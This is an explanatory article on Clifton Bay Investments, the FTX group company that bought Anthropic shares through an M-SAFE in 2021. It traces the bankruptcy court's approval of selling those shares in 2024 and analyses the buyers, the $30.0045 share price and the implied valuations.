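# Clifton Bay Investments and the sale of FTX's Anthropic shares

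## What was Clifton Bay Investments, and how did it come to own part of Anthropic?

Clifton Bay Investments LLC was an investment company in the FTX group, the cryptocurrency businesses that Sam Bankman-Fried controlled until November 2022. Its best-known asset was 44,539,240 shares in Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models. Clifton Bay acquired the shares for about $500 million under an October 2021 contract and sold them in 2024 for about $1.34 billion. By then it was bankrupt and needed a court's permission to sell them.

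Bankman-Fried's first firm was Alameda Research, which traded and invested in digital assets. He co-founded it in Berkeley, California, in 2017, according to the *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* that the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, filed against him. The FTX.com exchange followed in May 2019 and became one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges. Customers kept money and cryptocurrency there to trade. In early November 2022 they requested withdrawals faster than FTX could pay them, and the business failed within days. Bankman-Fried agreed to resign at about 4:30 a.m. on 11 November, and nearly all of the group's main companies filed for bankruptcy that day.

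They filed under chapter 11, the part of US bankruptcy law that lets a company reorganise or sell its assets under court supervision. The companies that filed are called the debtors, and their property is called the estate. The new management had to look after the estate for the benefit of creditors.

### Why the legal owner matters

Business groups often spread their investments over many companies. Each company can own property, borrow and face lawsuits in its own name, and one company's losses do not automatically fall on the others. A group's founders can also bring different partners into different ventures. Outsiders have little reason to care which company holds which asset while everyone is getting paid.

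When a company in a group becomes insolvent, it matters which company owns each asset. A creditor has a claim against the company that owes the money, and that company's property goes to its own creditors before anything passes to its owners. A customer of FTX.com therefore could not assume that the Anthropic shares belonged to the exchange. Only the legal owner can pass good title to a buyer, so a sale contract that named the wrong FTX company as seller would have been worth very little.

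John J. Ray III, a restructuring specialist who had worked on Enron after its collapse, replaced Bankman-Fried as chief executive. *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions* (Ray, 2022) divided the group into four "silos": the American exchange business, the international exchange business, Alameda, and a Ventures Silo for private investments, which included Clifton Bay. Each silo got at least one independent director (Rishi Jain for Ventures) because Ray expected "a multitude of intercompany claims", meaning debts that FTX companies would try to collect from one another. The Delaware court handled the cases jointly for procedural purposes only, so each debtor still had its own assets and debts at that stage.

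### A sister company of Alameda

The *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024), the contract for the first of the two Anthropic sales, identifies the seller as a Delaware limited liability company "formerly known as Alameda Research Ventures LLC". Despite its old name, Clifton Bay was not a subsidiary of Alameda, though Bankman-Fried controlled both companies. On Ray's chart, he held 67% of Clifton Bay directly, and his co-founders Gary Wang and Nishad Singh held 23% and 10%. Alameda belonged 90% to Bankman-Fried and 10% to Wang.

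Most of the money came from Alameda, in effect as loans. Clifton Bay's balance sheet for 30 September 2022 showed assets of $1.52 billion, almost all of it investments, with $245,000 in cash. Its debts were less than $1 million below its assets and included $1.4 billion owed to Alameda Research Ltd, a British Virgin Islands company in the Alameda silo. The SEC, the US securities regulator, alleged that Bankman-Fried used FTX customers' funds for undisclosed venture investments.

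Ray had no confidence in these figures because they were unaudited and dated from Bankman-Fried's time in charge. If they are roughly right, Alameda Research Ltd was by far Clifton Bay's largest creditor, so it had a strong interest in the sale price of the Anthropic shares even though it owned none of them. Press accounts that describe "Alameda" or "FTX" as holding the shares obscure this difference between creditor and owner.

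Three other companies in the group are easy to confuse with Clifton Bay.

| Company | Place of registration | Owner in November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Clifton Bay Investments LLC (formerly Alameda Research Ventures LLC) | Delaware | Bankman-Fried, Wang and Singh |
| Clifton Bay Investments Ltd | British Virgin Islands | Clifton Bay Investments LLC |
| Maclaurin Investments Ltd (formerly Alameda Ventures Ltd) | Seychelles | Alameda Research Ltd |
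| FTX Ventures Ltd | British Virgin Islands | Paper Bird Inc., which also held about 75% of the company behind FTX.com |

Maclaurin is the most likely source of error. The former names of Maclaurin and Clifton Bay differ by little more than the word "Research", and Maclaurin really was an Alameda subsidiary. It also made venture investments, so a phrase like "Alameda's venture arm" could mean either company.

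### The change of name

Neither Ray's declaration nor the 2024 sale agreement gives a date or reason for Alameda Research Ventures' change of name to Clifton Bay. The declaration uses the new name, and the agreement records the former one.

The bankruptcy papers show that the name had changed by 10 November 2022. The petition of West Realm Shires Services (2022), the company that ran the FTX US exchange, has attached to it the one-page authority with which Bankman-Fried handed over the group. That document is dated 10 November and names Clifton Bay Investments LLC as one of seven "Top Companies". The change therefore came before the bankruptcy, so Ray's team cannot have made it to distance the assets from the Alameda name.

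Bankman-Fried's own management may have had that motive. Alameda Ventures also dropped "Alameda" from its name when it became Maclaurin, and two such changes suggest a policy, though this is a guess that no filing confirms. A note to Clifton Bay's September 2022 balance sheet still lists "Alameda Ventures Ltd" as a creditor, while Ray's declaration elsewhere calls the same company Maclaurin. That renaming, at least, may have been recent, or the bookkeepers may not have updated the name, which is plausible given FTX's poor record-keeping.

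Ray's power to sign for Clifton Bay comes from the same one-page document. It made him chief executive of every company in the group, with "plenary authority" to exercise all the powers that the law allows an owner to delegate to an officer, including the power to file for bankruptcy. Clifton Bay was number 41 on the petition's list of 134 companies. Sixteen months later, the signature block of the *Purchase and Sale Agreement* named Ray as Clifton Bay's "Authorized Signatory". The agreement also records that Clifton Bay's own governing body had approved the sale.

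### What else Clifton Bay owned

Anthropic was the largest known investment in a broad portfolio. Its $500 million purchase price was about a third of the $1.49 billion of investments on the September 2022 balance sheet. Ray's summary of the Ventures Silo lists Anthropic alongside the investment firm K5, the banking app Dave, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital and the blockchain developer Mysten Labs. The list covers the whole silo, so Clifton Bay may not have owned every investment on it.

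The Sequoia interest is better documented. Alameda's venture arm acquired it in March 2022 by committing $100 million, to be paid when the fund's managers asked for it. Sequoia had called up only about half of that, according to The Middle Market's *Bankrupt FTX Estate to Sell Sequoia Stake to Abu Dhabi Firm*, which reported on the court filing. The estate agreed to sell the interest to an investment company owned by the Abu Dhabi government for $45 million, somewhat less than the venture arm had paid in.

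After the bankruptcy, Clifton Bay sued to recover some of the money it had paid out. OffshoreAlert's *Clifton Bay Investments* summarizes the complaints. In one case, Clifton Bay sued over $11.5 million that had gone to FBH Corporation, Farmington State Bank and their associate Jean Chalopin. It alleged that the payment was a fraudulent transfer, which in bankruptcy law can mean only that the payer was insolvent and got too little in return. In another, Clifton Bay and Alameda Research Ltd sought $700 million from K5 and the people behind it. In a third, Clifton Bay and two other FTX companies sought more than $100 million from the investment firm SkyBridge and its founder, Anthony Scaramucci.

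Only the $11.5 million is clearly Clifton Bay's own. The summaries of the K5 and SkyBridge suits do not break down the sums by plaintiff, so the whole $700 million should not be counted as a Clifton Bay investment.

### From the M-SAFE to Series B shares

A schedule to the 2024 sale agreement lists the documents behind Clifton Bay's holding in Anthropic. The oldest are an "M-SAFE" and a purchase agreement for it, both dated 5 October 2021. Clifton Bay did not hold Anthropic shares at first.

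A SAFE is a "simple agreement for future equity". The investor pays now and receives shares later, usually when the company next raises money at a fixed price per share. This spares a young company from having to agree on its value straight away. Wilson Sonsini's *SAFEx* (2021), a law firm's standard terms from the same year, shows the usual mechanism. At the first closing of the next equity round the SAFE converts automatically into preferred stock, a class of shares that normally ranks ahead of common stock if the company is sold or wound up. The basic formula is:

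number of shares = amount invested ÷ price per share in the new round

Many SAFEs also offer the early investor a better price than new investors get, through a discount or a cap on the company's valuation. The investor receives the number of shares given by the basic formula or by the discount or cap, whichever is greater. If someone puts $1,000 into a SAFE and the next round prices shares at $10, the basic formula yields 100 shares. A 20% discount lowers the price to $8, so the same $1,000 yields 125 shares.

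The schedule gives only titles and dates, so it does not show whether Anthropic's M-SAFE included a discount or a cap, or what the M stands for. The parties amended the purchase agreement on 4 March and 27 April 2022. The amendments may have changed how much Clifton Bay would pay or when, but this is an inference from their titles, which refer to the purchase agreement and not to the M-SAFE itself.

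The holding then became Series B preferred stock, the class that Anthropic issued in its $580 million funding round in 2022. That total appears to include the M-SAFE money, in which case Clifton Bay supplied about 86% of the round. The agreement behind the investment was about six months old when the second amendment was signed in the spring of 2022.

Clifton Bay paid about $500 million for 44,539,240 shares, an average of about $11.23 a share. Other investors in the Series B round may have paid more if the M-SAFE carried a discount.

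### How 13.56% became 7.84%

After the Series B round, Clifton Bay's shares made up 13.56% of Anthropic on a fully diluted basis, which counts every option and convertible security as if it were already a share. By January 2024 the figure was about 7.84%, according to the debtors' motion for court permission to sell, as reported in *FTX Seeks to Sell 8% Stake in Anthropic for Sake of 'Shareholders'* (2024).

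Clifton Bay had not sold anything in between. In the *Purchase and Sale Agreement* it gave the buyers a formal assurance that it had not disposed of, converted or redeemed any part of the holding. The percentage fell because Anthropic had issued new shares, and rights to shares, to other people. This is dilution, and the two percentages are enough to work out its size:

- After the Series B round: 44,539,240 ÷ 0.1356 ≈ 328 million shares in total.
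- In January 2024: 44,539,240 ÷ 0.0784 ≈ 568 million shares in total.

The total had grown by roughly 240 million shares, or 73%, while Clifton Bay's number stayed the same, so its percentage shrank by about 42%. Anthropic may have been issuing more shares that month. It restated its certificate of incorporation on 29 January 2024 and its main agreements with investors the next day, which companies commonly do when they close a new funding round.

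Such dilution doesn't necessarily cost the holder money. If new investors pay a higher price per share than before, the existing shares gain value even though they make up a smaller part of the company. At the $11.23 per share that Clifton Bay paid, all of Anthropic's fully diluted shares after the Series B round would have been worth about $3.7 billion. By January 2024 there were more shares, so Anthropic had to be worth about $6.4 billion for Clifton Bay to get its $500 million back.

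## How did the bankruptcy court allow the shares to be sold?

By early 2024 Anthropic was worth more than twice what Clifton Bay needed to break even. Bloomberg's *FTX Cash Pile of $6.4 Billion Set to Jump* (2024) gives two valuations: $18.4 billion in funding talks late in 2023, and $15 billion in a press report from February 2024. Either would have made the shares worth more than $1 billion. But Clifton Bay needed court approval to sell them. Under section 363 of the US bankruptcy code, a company in chapter 11 must get approval for any sale outside its everyday business, and its creditors must first have notice and a chance to object.

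Judge John Dorsey of the Delaware bankruptcy court oversaw the debtors' joint case, *In re FTX Trading Ltd.* (No. 22-11068). The debtors could already sell minor investments quickly, because on 13 February 2023 the court had approved sales of assets of "relatively de minimis value", according to The Block's *Court approves sale of certain FTX investments, tokens and equity shares* (2023). About 185 of the group's investments had cost $1 million or less. The Anthropic stake had cost $500 million and needed a separate order.

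The debtors first tried to sell the Anthropic shares in June 2023. They paused the sale after bidders had spent months on due diligence (their own checks on the company), according to CoinDesk's *FTX Estate Can Sell Near 8% Stake in AI StartUp Anthropic* (2024). The article doesn't give a reason for the pause or make clear whether the months of checks came before or after June.

The delay probably helped the estate. CoinDesk reports that Anthropic's valuation had tripled to $15 billion, but doesn't say since when. If Anthropic was worth about $5 billion at the time of the first attempt, even the original 13.56% holding would have been worth about $680 million, roughly half of what the estate eventually received.

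### The motion of February 2024

The debtors tried again with a motion on Friday 2 February 2024. (Reuters dates the filing to 3 February, but Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake* places it on the Friday.) They asked Dorsey to approve a set of rules, the "sale procedures", rather than a particular buyer. Under these rules, they could sell to whoever made a good enough offer.

The procedures allowed the shares to be sold at auction or privately. In an auction, bidders compete under rules set in advance. In a private sale, the seller negotiates with buyers of its choice and takes the result to the court. Only qualified bidders could take part in either type of sale, according to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site.

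The debtors wanted to sell quickly because they thought the price might fall. They argued that shares in young AI companies were volatile and that a separate motion for each sale, with the usual notice period, could take longer than a good offer stayed open. They also wanted to sell before Anthropic raised more money and diluted the holding further. This second argument adds little, because only a funding round at a lower share price would have hurt Clifton Bay, and the volatility argument already covered that risk.

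The debtors also asked for permission to sell the shares in portions, at different times and by different means. They planned to take Anthropic's own fundraising into account when timing the sales. A new funding round shows buyers what other investors recently agreed to pay, which is useful when a company isn't listed on a stock market. The debtors ended up selling about two-thirds of the shares in the first sale and the rest in the second.

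The motion contained a "reference price", which The Block describes as the price the debtors were seeking, but their lawyers blacked it out in the public version. The lawyers argued that publishing it could discourage higher offers. This is plausible, because a bidder who knows that the seller will accept $25 a share has little reason to offer $30. But it meant that ordinary customers had to decide whether to object without knowing what price the debtors considered fair.

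In a second motion, the debtors asked Dorsey to shorten the notice period so that he could hear the matter on 22 February, with objections due by 15 February. Federal bankruptcy rules normally require 21 days' notice of a sale to creditors, but the proposed hearing was 20 days away.

### Whose shares were they?

David Adler, a lawyer at McCarter & English, objected on behalf of four former FTX customers. They argued that FTX did not own the Anthropic shares, because it had bought them with money embezzled from customers' deposits, according to Reuters' *Crypto exchange FTX to sell shares in AI startup Anthropic* (2024).

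The argument has a long history in property law. If a thief buys a painting with stolen money, the victim can ask a court to treat the painting as held in trust for the victim. Property that a bankrupt company holds in trust for someone else does not go to its general creditors. If the customers had won this argument, the shares or the money from selling them would have gone to the customers whose deposits had paid for the shares.

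A great deal of money could depend on who owned the shares. The debtors planned to repay customers based on the value of their cryptocurrency in November 2022, so an ordinary customer had a claim for a fixed number of dollars. The owner of the shares would also be entitled to their increase in value.

Bankman-Fried's criminal trial had made the customers' account of the money much more credible. On 2 November 2023, a New York jury convicted him on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy for a scheme that stole billions of dollars from customers. But the jury did not have to decide which assets the stolen money had bought. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, writes that Bankman-Fried was illegally using customers' money for "numerous other bets" when he invested in Anthropic, but does not say that customers' money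 paid for the Anthropic shares.

Clifton Bay's accounts support the same conclusion as the verdict. The company had borrowed most of its money from Alameda Research Ltd, within a group whose founder was taking customers' money. Customers' deposits therefore very probably paid for at least part of the $500 million. It is much harder to establish how much they paid for and whose deposits they were.

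The main weakness in the objection was the difficulty of tracing the money. Someone who claims property bought with stolen money normally has to trace their own money to the purchase. In an earlier dispute over cryptocurrency held on the exchange, the debtors' lawyer Andrew Dietderich had argued that nobody could do this, because FTX had mixed customers' funds together in a general account. The American Bankruptcy Institute, which reported his argument, put the number of customers at nearly 10 million. Adler's four clients would have had to explain why the Anthropic shares belonged to them and not to all the other customers whose money was in the same pool, even though it seems unfair for victims to lose their property because the thief pooled it.

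### The compromise at the hearing

The two sides reached a compromise in court on 22 February, so Dorsey did not have to resolve any of this then. The customers let the sale go ahead, and in return they kept the right to argue later that the proceeds belonged to them.

Dietderich told the court, "We're selling the Anthropic shares as we are selling everything," according to The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic*. He saw no difference between the customers' rights in Anthropic and in any other property, since all the proceeds went into "blended unsegregated accounts". He added that the estate had $6.4 billion in cash, enough to pay any group of customers that convinced a court it had owned the shares.

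This was a good answer to the fear that the money would be gone before the customers could prove their case, but it did not address the loss of any later rise in the shares' price, which would go to the buyers. Someone who really owned the shares might have preferred to keep them.

The shared accounts were also why the customers wanted new wording in the order. When a bankrupt company sells property free of other people's claims, those claims usually move to the proceeds of the sale. Here the proceeds were going into a master account that all the debtors used, where they would mix with money from other sources. The customers could have ended up with a claim to proceeds that nobody could identify.

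According to McCarter & English, the added language made clear that property interests in the proceeds attached to a debtor's interest in the master account. That debtor would presumably be Clifton Bay. If it deposited $884 million from a sale, it would have an $884 million interest in the common balance, and a customer who proved a property interest in the proceeds could claim against that amount without identifying particular dollars.

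The wording protected the customers' argument without conceding it was right. Dorsey called the proposed order "appropriate" and approved the motion. When the second sale came before him that summer, some creditors were still arguing that the shares should have gone to customers.

### Why the order has two dates

Press reports date the approval to 22 February, while the *Purchase and Sale Agreement* states that the court entered the procedures order, docket item 8215, on 29 February. Both dates are probably right, because a judge can announce a decision at a hearing before the court enters the written order on its docket, the numbered list of everything filed in a case. The parties had changed the order's text at the hearing, which would explain the week's delay.

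CoinDesk's report fits this explanation less well, because it attributes the news of the approval to "court filings from Thursday", meaning 22 February. CoinDesk may have been referring loosely to the proposed order. The agreement is better evidence for the date of the final order, because the buyers' right to the shares depended on that order and their lawyers had good reason to identify it correctly.

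The usual 14-day limit for an appeal runs from the later date, when the order was entered, so it expired on 14 March. Clifton Bay signed the first sale agreement eight days later.

The procedures order authorised sales that followed the procedures, but Clifton Bay still needed the court to approve each deal. The debtors had to file a notice of the deal and then obtain a "sale order", a template for which came with the procedures order. This gave creditors another chance to object, but only a short one. For the first sale, the debtors filed the papers on 22 March and objections were due by 1 April, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*.

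### What the buyers agreed to

The agreement of 22 March provided for a section 363 sale "free and clear" of liens. A lien is usually a creditor's right over property that secures a debt, but the agreement defines the word to include almost any claim or interest. This would cover the customers' claim to own the shares, so the buyers did not have to fear being pursued by Adler's clients. A buyer could also ask the court to find that it had acted in good faith. Under section 363(m), such a buyer generally keeps its purchase even if a higher court later overturns the approval, unless a court has halted the sale in the meantime.

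The shares were still subject to Anthropic's transfer restrictions after the sale. These restrictions came from Anthropic's agreements with its investors, including one on rights of first refusal, which typically let a company or its existing investors buy shares on the terms an outsider has offered. Each buyer had to accept these agreements as if it had been an original party to them.

Anthropic also took part in the transfer. At closing, the seller and each buyer had to exchange signed transfer papers, including a three-way agreement with Anthropic and any consent its investor agreements required. Bankruptcy law could clear other people's claims to the shares, but the parties still needed Anthropic's cooperation to complete the deal as written. Anthropic therefore had some influence over who became a shareholder, though the agreement does not show whether it rejected any buyers.

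The buyers took on most of the risk. They acknowledged that Clifton Bay might have important undisclosed information about Anthropic, that this information might be bad for them, and that they could not cancel the purchase or claim damages on that ground. They accepted the shares "as is", and Clifton Bay's few assurances, such as its statement that it owned the shares, expired at closing.

These terms are harsh, but they suit a bankrupt seller. The estate wanted to distribute the money to creditors, which would have been difficult if buyers could bring claims years later over what Clifton Bay had known. The buyers had at least confirmed that they were experienced investors with their own advisers.

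Clifton Bay could also withdraw much more easily than the buyers. It could end the agreement, without owing the buyers anything, if its governing body decided that going ahead "could be inconsistent" with its fiduciary duties, which in a bankruptcy include getting the best value for creditors. A buyer could not withdraw on the grounds that Anthropic's prospects had worsened, and Clifton Bay could ask a court to make the buyer complete the purchase. Either side could normally cancel a purchase that had not closed by 20 July 2024.

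### How a higher bid would have worked

Until the court entered the sale order, Clifton Bay could keep looking for better offers. If it agreed to sell all the shares in the deal to someone else, its agreement with the original buyers would end automatically, and they would receive no compensation.

The agreement also let Clifton Bay take shares from existing buyers if a new buyer offered a higher price for only some of the shares. Clifton Bay would start with the buyers paying the least, and those paying the same price would lose shares in proportion to their allocations.

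All the buyers on the original schedule were paying $30.0045 a share, for 29,465,891 shares in total. Suppose that a newcomer had offered $31 for 1,000,000 shares and Clifton Bay had taken them all from the existing buyers:

- Each buyer's loss: 1,000,000 ÷ 29,465,891 ≈ 3.4% of its allocation.
- Loss for the trading firm Jane Street: 3,332,833 × 0.0339 ≈ 113,000 shares.
- Extra money for the estate: 1,000,000 × ($31 − $30.0045) = $995,500.

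Clifton Bay would have had to warn the buyers in writing, and each could then raise its own price until the newcomer signed. A small increase might have been enough for a buyer to keep its shares. If Jane Street alone had added one cent a share, at a cost of about $33,000, it would no longer have been among the lowest-paying buyers. The whole million shares would have come from the others, each of which would have lost about 3.8% of its shares. The others could have added a cent too, and the estate would have gained from every round of increases.

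Clifton Bay could have raised far more cash by selling the newcomer a million of the roughly 15 million shares it still held outside this agreement. That sale would have brought in $31 million without taking any shares from the existing buyers. The power to reduce allocations was therefore most useful for pushing up the price, or for supplying a newcomer who wanted more shares than Clifton Bay had left.

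### Approval and closing

Neither sale has a well-documented approval date. The agreement and the deadline for objections give a rough range for the first sale. Each buyer's purchase was due to close on the second business day after its conditions were met, including the court's entry of the sale order. If Dorsey waited for the 1 April deadline to pass, the first purchases could have closed in the first week of April 2024. The buyers closed separately, so there may not have been a single closing date. A closing after the cancellation date of 20 July is unlikely, though the parties could have agreed to one.

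The debtors filed the papers for the second sale on 31 May 2024. BeInCrypto's *Bankrupt FTX to Earn $800 Million from Anthropic Stake Sale* describes the sales as still awaiting Dorsey's approval then, but it combines the two sales in one sentence, so it is poor evidence that the first was still pending. If creditors again had about ten days to object, Dorsey could have approved the second sale as early as about 10 June. Grigera Naón dates the sale of the shares to 2024, so the final closings would have fallen between mid-June and the end of that year.

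## Who bought the shares, and what did they pay?

Clifton Bay sold its 44,539,240 Anthropic shares in two sales at $30.0045 a share, to 24 buyers in March 2024 and to 21 buyers in the sale that the debtors filed on 31 May. The sales raised about $1.34 billion. Both were secondary sales, in which a holder sells existing shares, so Anthropic received none of the money. One buyer, an investment company owned by Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, Mubadala, bought more than a third of the shares.

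| Sale | Buyer | Shares | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | ATIC Third International Investment Company (Mubadala) | 16,664,167 | $500.0 million |
| March | Jane Street Global Trading | 3,332,833 | $100.0 million |
| March | Funds managed by Fidelity | 1,499,775 | $45.0 million |
| March | HOF Capital AF Growth | 999,850 | $30.0 million |
| March | GA-IP Opportunities II (Golden Arc and Iron Pine) | 833,208 | $25.0 million |
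| March | Fund FG-BLU (Forge Investments) | 833,201 | $25.0 million |
| March | Craig Falls | 666,667 | $20.0 million |
| March | The Ford Foundation | 166,641 | $5.0 million |
| March | Omidyar Network Fund | 49,992 | $1.5 million |
| March | The Nathan Cummings Foundation | 33,328 | $1.0 million |
| March | 14 other buyers | 4,386,229 | $131.6 million |
| March | Total | 29,465,891 | $884.1 million |
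| May | G Squared | 4,499,325 | $135.0 million |
| May | 20 other buyers | 10,574,024 | $317.3 million |
| May | Total | 15,073,349 | $452.3 million |

### The March buyers

The March figures come from the list of buyers at the end of the *Purchase and Sale Agreement*. The exact total was $884,109,327. ATIC bought 57% of the shares in that sale, and the three largest buyers together bought 73%. CoinDesk (2024) describes ATIC as a technology investment company that Mubadala wholly owns.

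Jane Street, where Bankman-Fried worked before he founded Alameda, paid $100 million for Anthropic shares in March. Even if it had also bought every share in the second sale that G Squared did not, it would have spent only about $417 million in total. Grigera Naón writes that Jane Street spent $1.34 billion, but that is what all the buyers in both sales paid.

The Fidelity entry covers at least six funds, which signed the agreement separately. Three are Canadian and three are American technology funds. The list's 24 entries therefore represent at least 29 legal buyers.

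The charitable foundations made some of the smallest purchases, and the Nathan Cummings Foundation made the smallest of all. Press accounts of the sale often mention the Ford Foundation, although it bought less than 0.6% of the shares. Its director of mission investments signed for it, which suggests that the money came from the part of its portfolio meant to serve its charitable aims as well as earn a return.

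Craig Falls was the only person on the list who bought in his own name. He agreed to pay about $20 million, four times as much as the Ford Foundation did. The agreement does not list an employer or firm for him.

### The second sale

Clifton Bay had 15,073,349 shares left after the March sale. At the March price of $30.0045 each, they were worth $452,268,300, within $70,000 of the $452.2 million that BeInCrypto reported from the filing of 31 May. Cryptonews, in *FTX Estate Sells Off Remaining Anthropic Holdings Amid Bankruptcy Proceedings*, also reported that the price was the same as in March. The close match between the two totals also indicates that the total number of shares in the first sale barely changed after signing, though individual buyers' allocations may have.

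The venture capital firm G Squared led the second group of buyers and spent $135 million, according to BeInCrypto. At the March price, that buys about 4.5 million shares, or about 30% of the roughly 15 million on sale. BeInCrypto wrongly says that G Squared bought about a third "of the 4.5 million shares", which would mean a price of about $90 a share. CoinGape's *FTX Exchange No Longer Have A Stake In AI Startup Anthropic* gives the correct share count and puts the number of other buyers at 20, most of them venture capital funds. BeInCrypto names three of them: Gemini Ventures, Fund SCVC-PV-LXVI and Fund FG-BLU, which had already bought in March.

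### What the price implied about Anthropic's value

Anthropic had about 568 million fully diluted shares in January 2024, so a price of $30.0045 per share valued the company at about $17.0 billion. CNBC, citing unnamed sources, reported in March that the shares were being sold at Anthropic's latest valuation, $18.4 billion.

The shares sold at the same price per share as in Anthropic's own funding round. Notice.co, which tracks prices of private shares, lists two classes of stock from the round, Series D-1 and D-3, at $30.0045 in its *Anthropic Report* (2024). Forge, a marketplace for private shares, gives $30.00 for both in *Anthropic stock*. The sale price matches Notice.co's figure to a hundredth of a cent, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so Clifton Bay and its advisers almost certainly took their price from the round.

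The two valuations differ because they imply different numbers of shares:

- $17.0 billion ÷ $30.0045 ≈ 568 million shares.
- $18.4 billion ÷ $30.0045 ≈ 613 million shares.

A valuation after a funding round normally includes the shares the company sells in that round, and the debtors' January count may have left some of these out. In December 2023 Anthropic was trying to raise $750 million, according to Blockworks. At the round's price, that would have added 25 million shares, enough to explain more than half of the difference.

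A similar explanation may apply to the $15 billion valuation that circulated in February 2024. Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules* treats the gap between $15 billion and $18 billion as a reason to be unsure how much the estate would receive. But Forge lists an October 2023 sale of Series D shares at a valuation of $14.55 billion, when the price was already $30.00 a share. Clifton Bay had a fixed number of shares, so its proceeds depended on the price per share, not the headline valuation.

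The buyers paid as much as investors who bought new shares from Anthropic, so Grigera Naón is wrong, by the standards of 2024, to say that the sales took place at "firesale prices". The buyers arguably got slightly less for their money, because their Series B shares may have had a smaller liquidation preference, the set sum that preferred shareholders usually receive before common shareholders get anything. Forge lists the preference for the Series D shares as one times their original price, or about $30 each. Notice.co gives the original price of the Series B shares as $11.2261, so if they had the same term, their preference would have been only about $11 each.

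The Series B price also matches the average that Clifton Bay paid, so the M-SAFE apparently gave it no discount.

Anthropic sold shares in its next round, the Series C in spring 2023, at the same price of $11.2261. If the debtors had sold at that price when they first tried, in June 2023, they would have recovered almost exactly the $500 million that Clifton Bay paid.

### Why was the price the same in May?

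If Clifton Bay copied the price from Anthropic's funding round, the unchanged price is weak evidence of how much buyers would have been willing to pay, so it doesn't show that demand for the shares was flat.

The March list looks like the result of an offer at a fixed price. The agreement allowed each buyer to have a different price, but all 24 had the same one. Most of the purchases also come to round sums, such as $500 million for ATIC, $100 million for Jane Street and $30 million for HOF Capital. The buyers seem to have said how much they wanted to invest, and their advisers or Clifton Bay's seem to have then divided that amount by $30.0045 to get the number of shares.

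According to Forge, Anthropic sold more Series D shares at $30.00 on 27 March, five days after the agreement. An investor who could buy from Anthropic at that price had no reason to pay Clifton Bay $35. Many of the smaller buyers probably could not buy from Anthropic, but the large ones could have set the price for everyone.

The evidence about demand in March is mixed. CNBC described sovereign wealth funds as "clamoring" for a stake, but also reported that organisers of investment vehicles were emailing venture capital firms to find participants. Clifton Bay then sold only two-thirds of its shares. It may not have had enough acceptable buyers for the rest, or it may have held some back hoping for a higher price, which it didn't get.

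By the end of May the round's price was at least two months old, and there are signs that the market had moved. Notice.co estimates the price of Anthropic shares in secondary trading at $29.72 for the first quarter of 2024 and $36.98 for the second. If Clifton Bay could have sold its last shares at the higher figure, it would have received about $105 million more:

15,073,349 × ($36.98 − $30.0045) ≈ $105 million

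Notice.co's estimates are a rough guide at best, because an algorithm produces them from trading and reference data, and much of the trading was indirect because Anthropic did not generally allow shareholders to transfer their shares. A price from small, indirect trades may not hold for a block of 15 million shares. Mutual funds that reported their Anthropic holdings for the third quarter of 2024 still valued them at an average of about $30.15 a share, though such funds often use the price from the last funding round until there is a new round.

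The estate therefore probably could have asked for somewhat more in May. But it got the full price of the round for a large block of non-voting shares, and such blocks often sell at a discount.

### Who was behind the buyers?

The March list names the legal buyers, but many of them were investing other people's money. Judging by their names and signature pages, about 13 of the 24 were special-purpose funds, which are companies or funds set up to pool several investors' money in one investment. Anthropic's records show only the fund as the shareholder. The 13 bought about 5.4 million shares, or 18% of the March total.

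Five of them had "Anthropic" in their names, and one press report concluded that Anthropic was buying its own shares. The agreement shows who really ran them:

| Fund | Organiser | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| MW LSVC Anthropic | Manhattan West | 609,908 |
| Anthropic Pine Road | QW Ventures | 333,283 |
| Hiive Anthropic Series II | Hiive | 305,319 |
| Hiive Anthropic Series I | Hiive | 177,907 |
| ID Fund – Anthropic Series | Millennia Capital | 166,641 |

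Such funds commonly take the name of the company whose shares they hold. Together these five paid about $48 million. Another buyer, Constitutional AI Governance Fund 2, was named after Anthropic's method of training its models on a set of written principles, but the list links it to Collab LTSE, not Anthropic.

The agreement does not name the funds' investors. Each buyer had to complete a bidder questionnaire that may have asked about them, but the answers are not part of the public contract. The buyers also promised that they were buying for their own account and not to resell the shares unlawfully, but a fund could make that promise and still have many investors of its own.

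The March list can leave out large purchases, as one that came to light in November 2026 shows. Hussain Sajwani, the founder of the Dubai property group DAMAC, said that his company paid $50 million for about 1.67 million of the FTX shares in 2024, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. At $30.0045 a share, $50 million buys about 1.67 million shares, which is consistent with his account. But neither Sajwani nor DAMAC is on the list, and the only buyers on it with that many shares are ATIC and Jane Street.

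DAMAC may have bought in the second sale, where 20 buyers shared about 10.6 million shares, or it could have invested through one or more funds. Sajwani says his chief investment officer telephoned at 11:30 p.m. and they had a couple of hours to bid, but this doesn't show how DAMAC invested. Gulf News calls him the first notable investor from the region to buy into Anthropic, but a Mubadala company had signed to buy ten times as much by 22 March.

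### Saudi and Emirati money

On the day of the first agreement, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi money and that the founders Dario and Daniela Amodei had told the bankers so. One of its sources said that Anthropic's executives had cited national security. According to the report, the Amodeis had a right to challenge potential buyers but did not plan to challenge other sovereign wealth funds, including Mubadala.

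According to The Block's report on the March buyers, FTX made the decision to exclude the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. CNBC's version is more plausible, because the estate had little reason of its own to turn away a rich buyer, and Anthropic's consent was part of the transfer papers. The exclusion may not have cost the estate anything, since CNBC does not report that the fund had made an offer.

Anthropic declined to comment at the time. CNBC suggested that the company might have been worried about technology with both civilian and military uses, a particular concern of the US committee that reviews foreign investments. It also mentioned Saudi Arabia's human rights record and warming relations with China. The concern about technology could also apply to an Emirati state fund, so it does not explain why Anthropic treated the two countries differently. CNBC reported that the shares had no voting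 rights, but that does not explain the difference either, since a Saudi buyer would also have had no votes.

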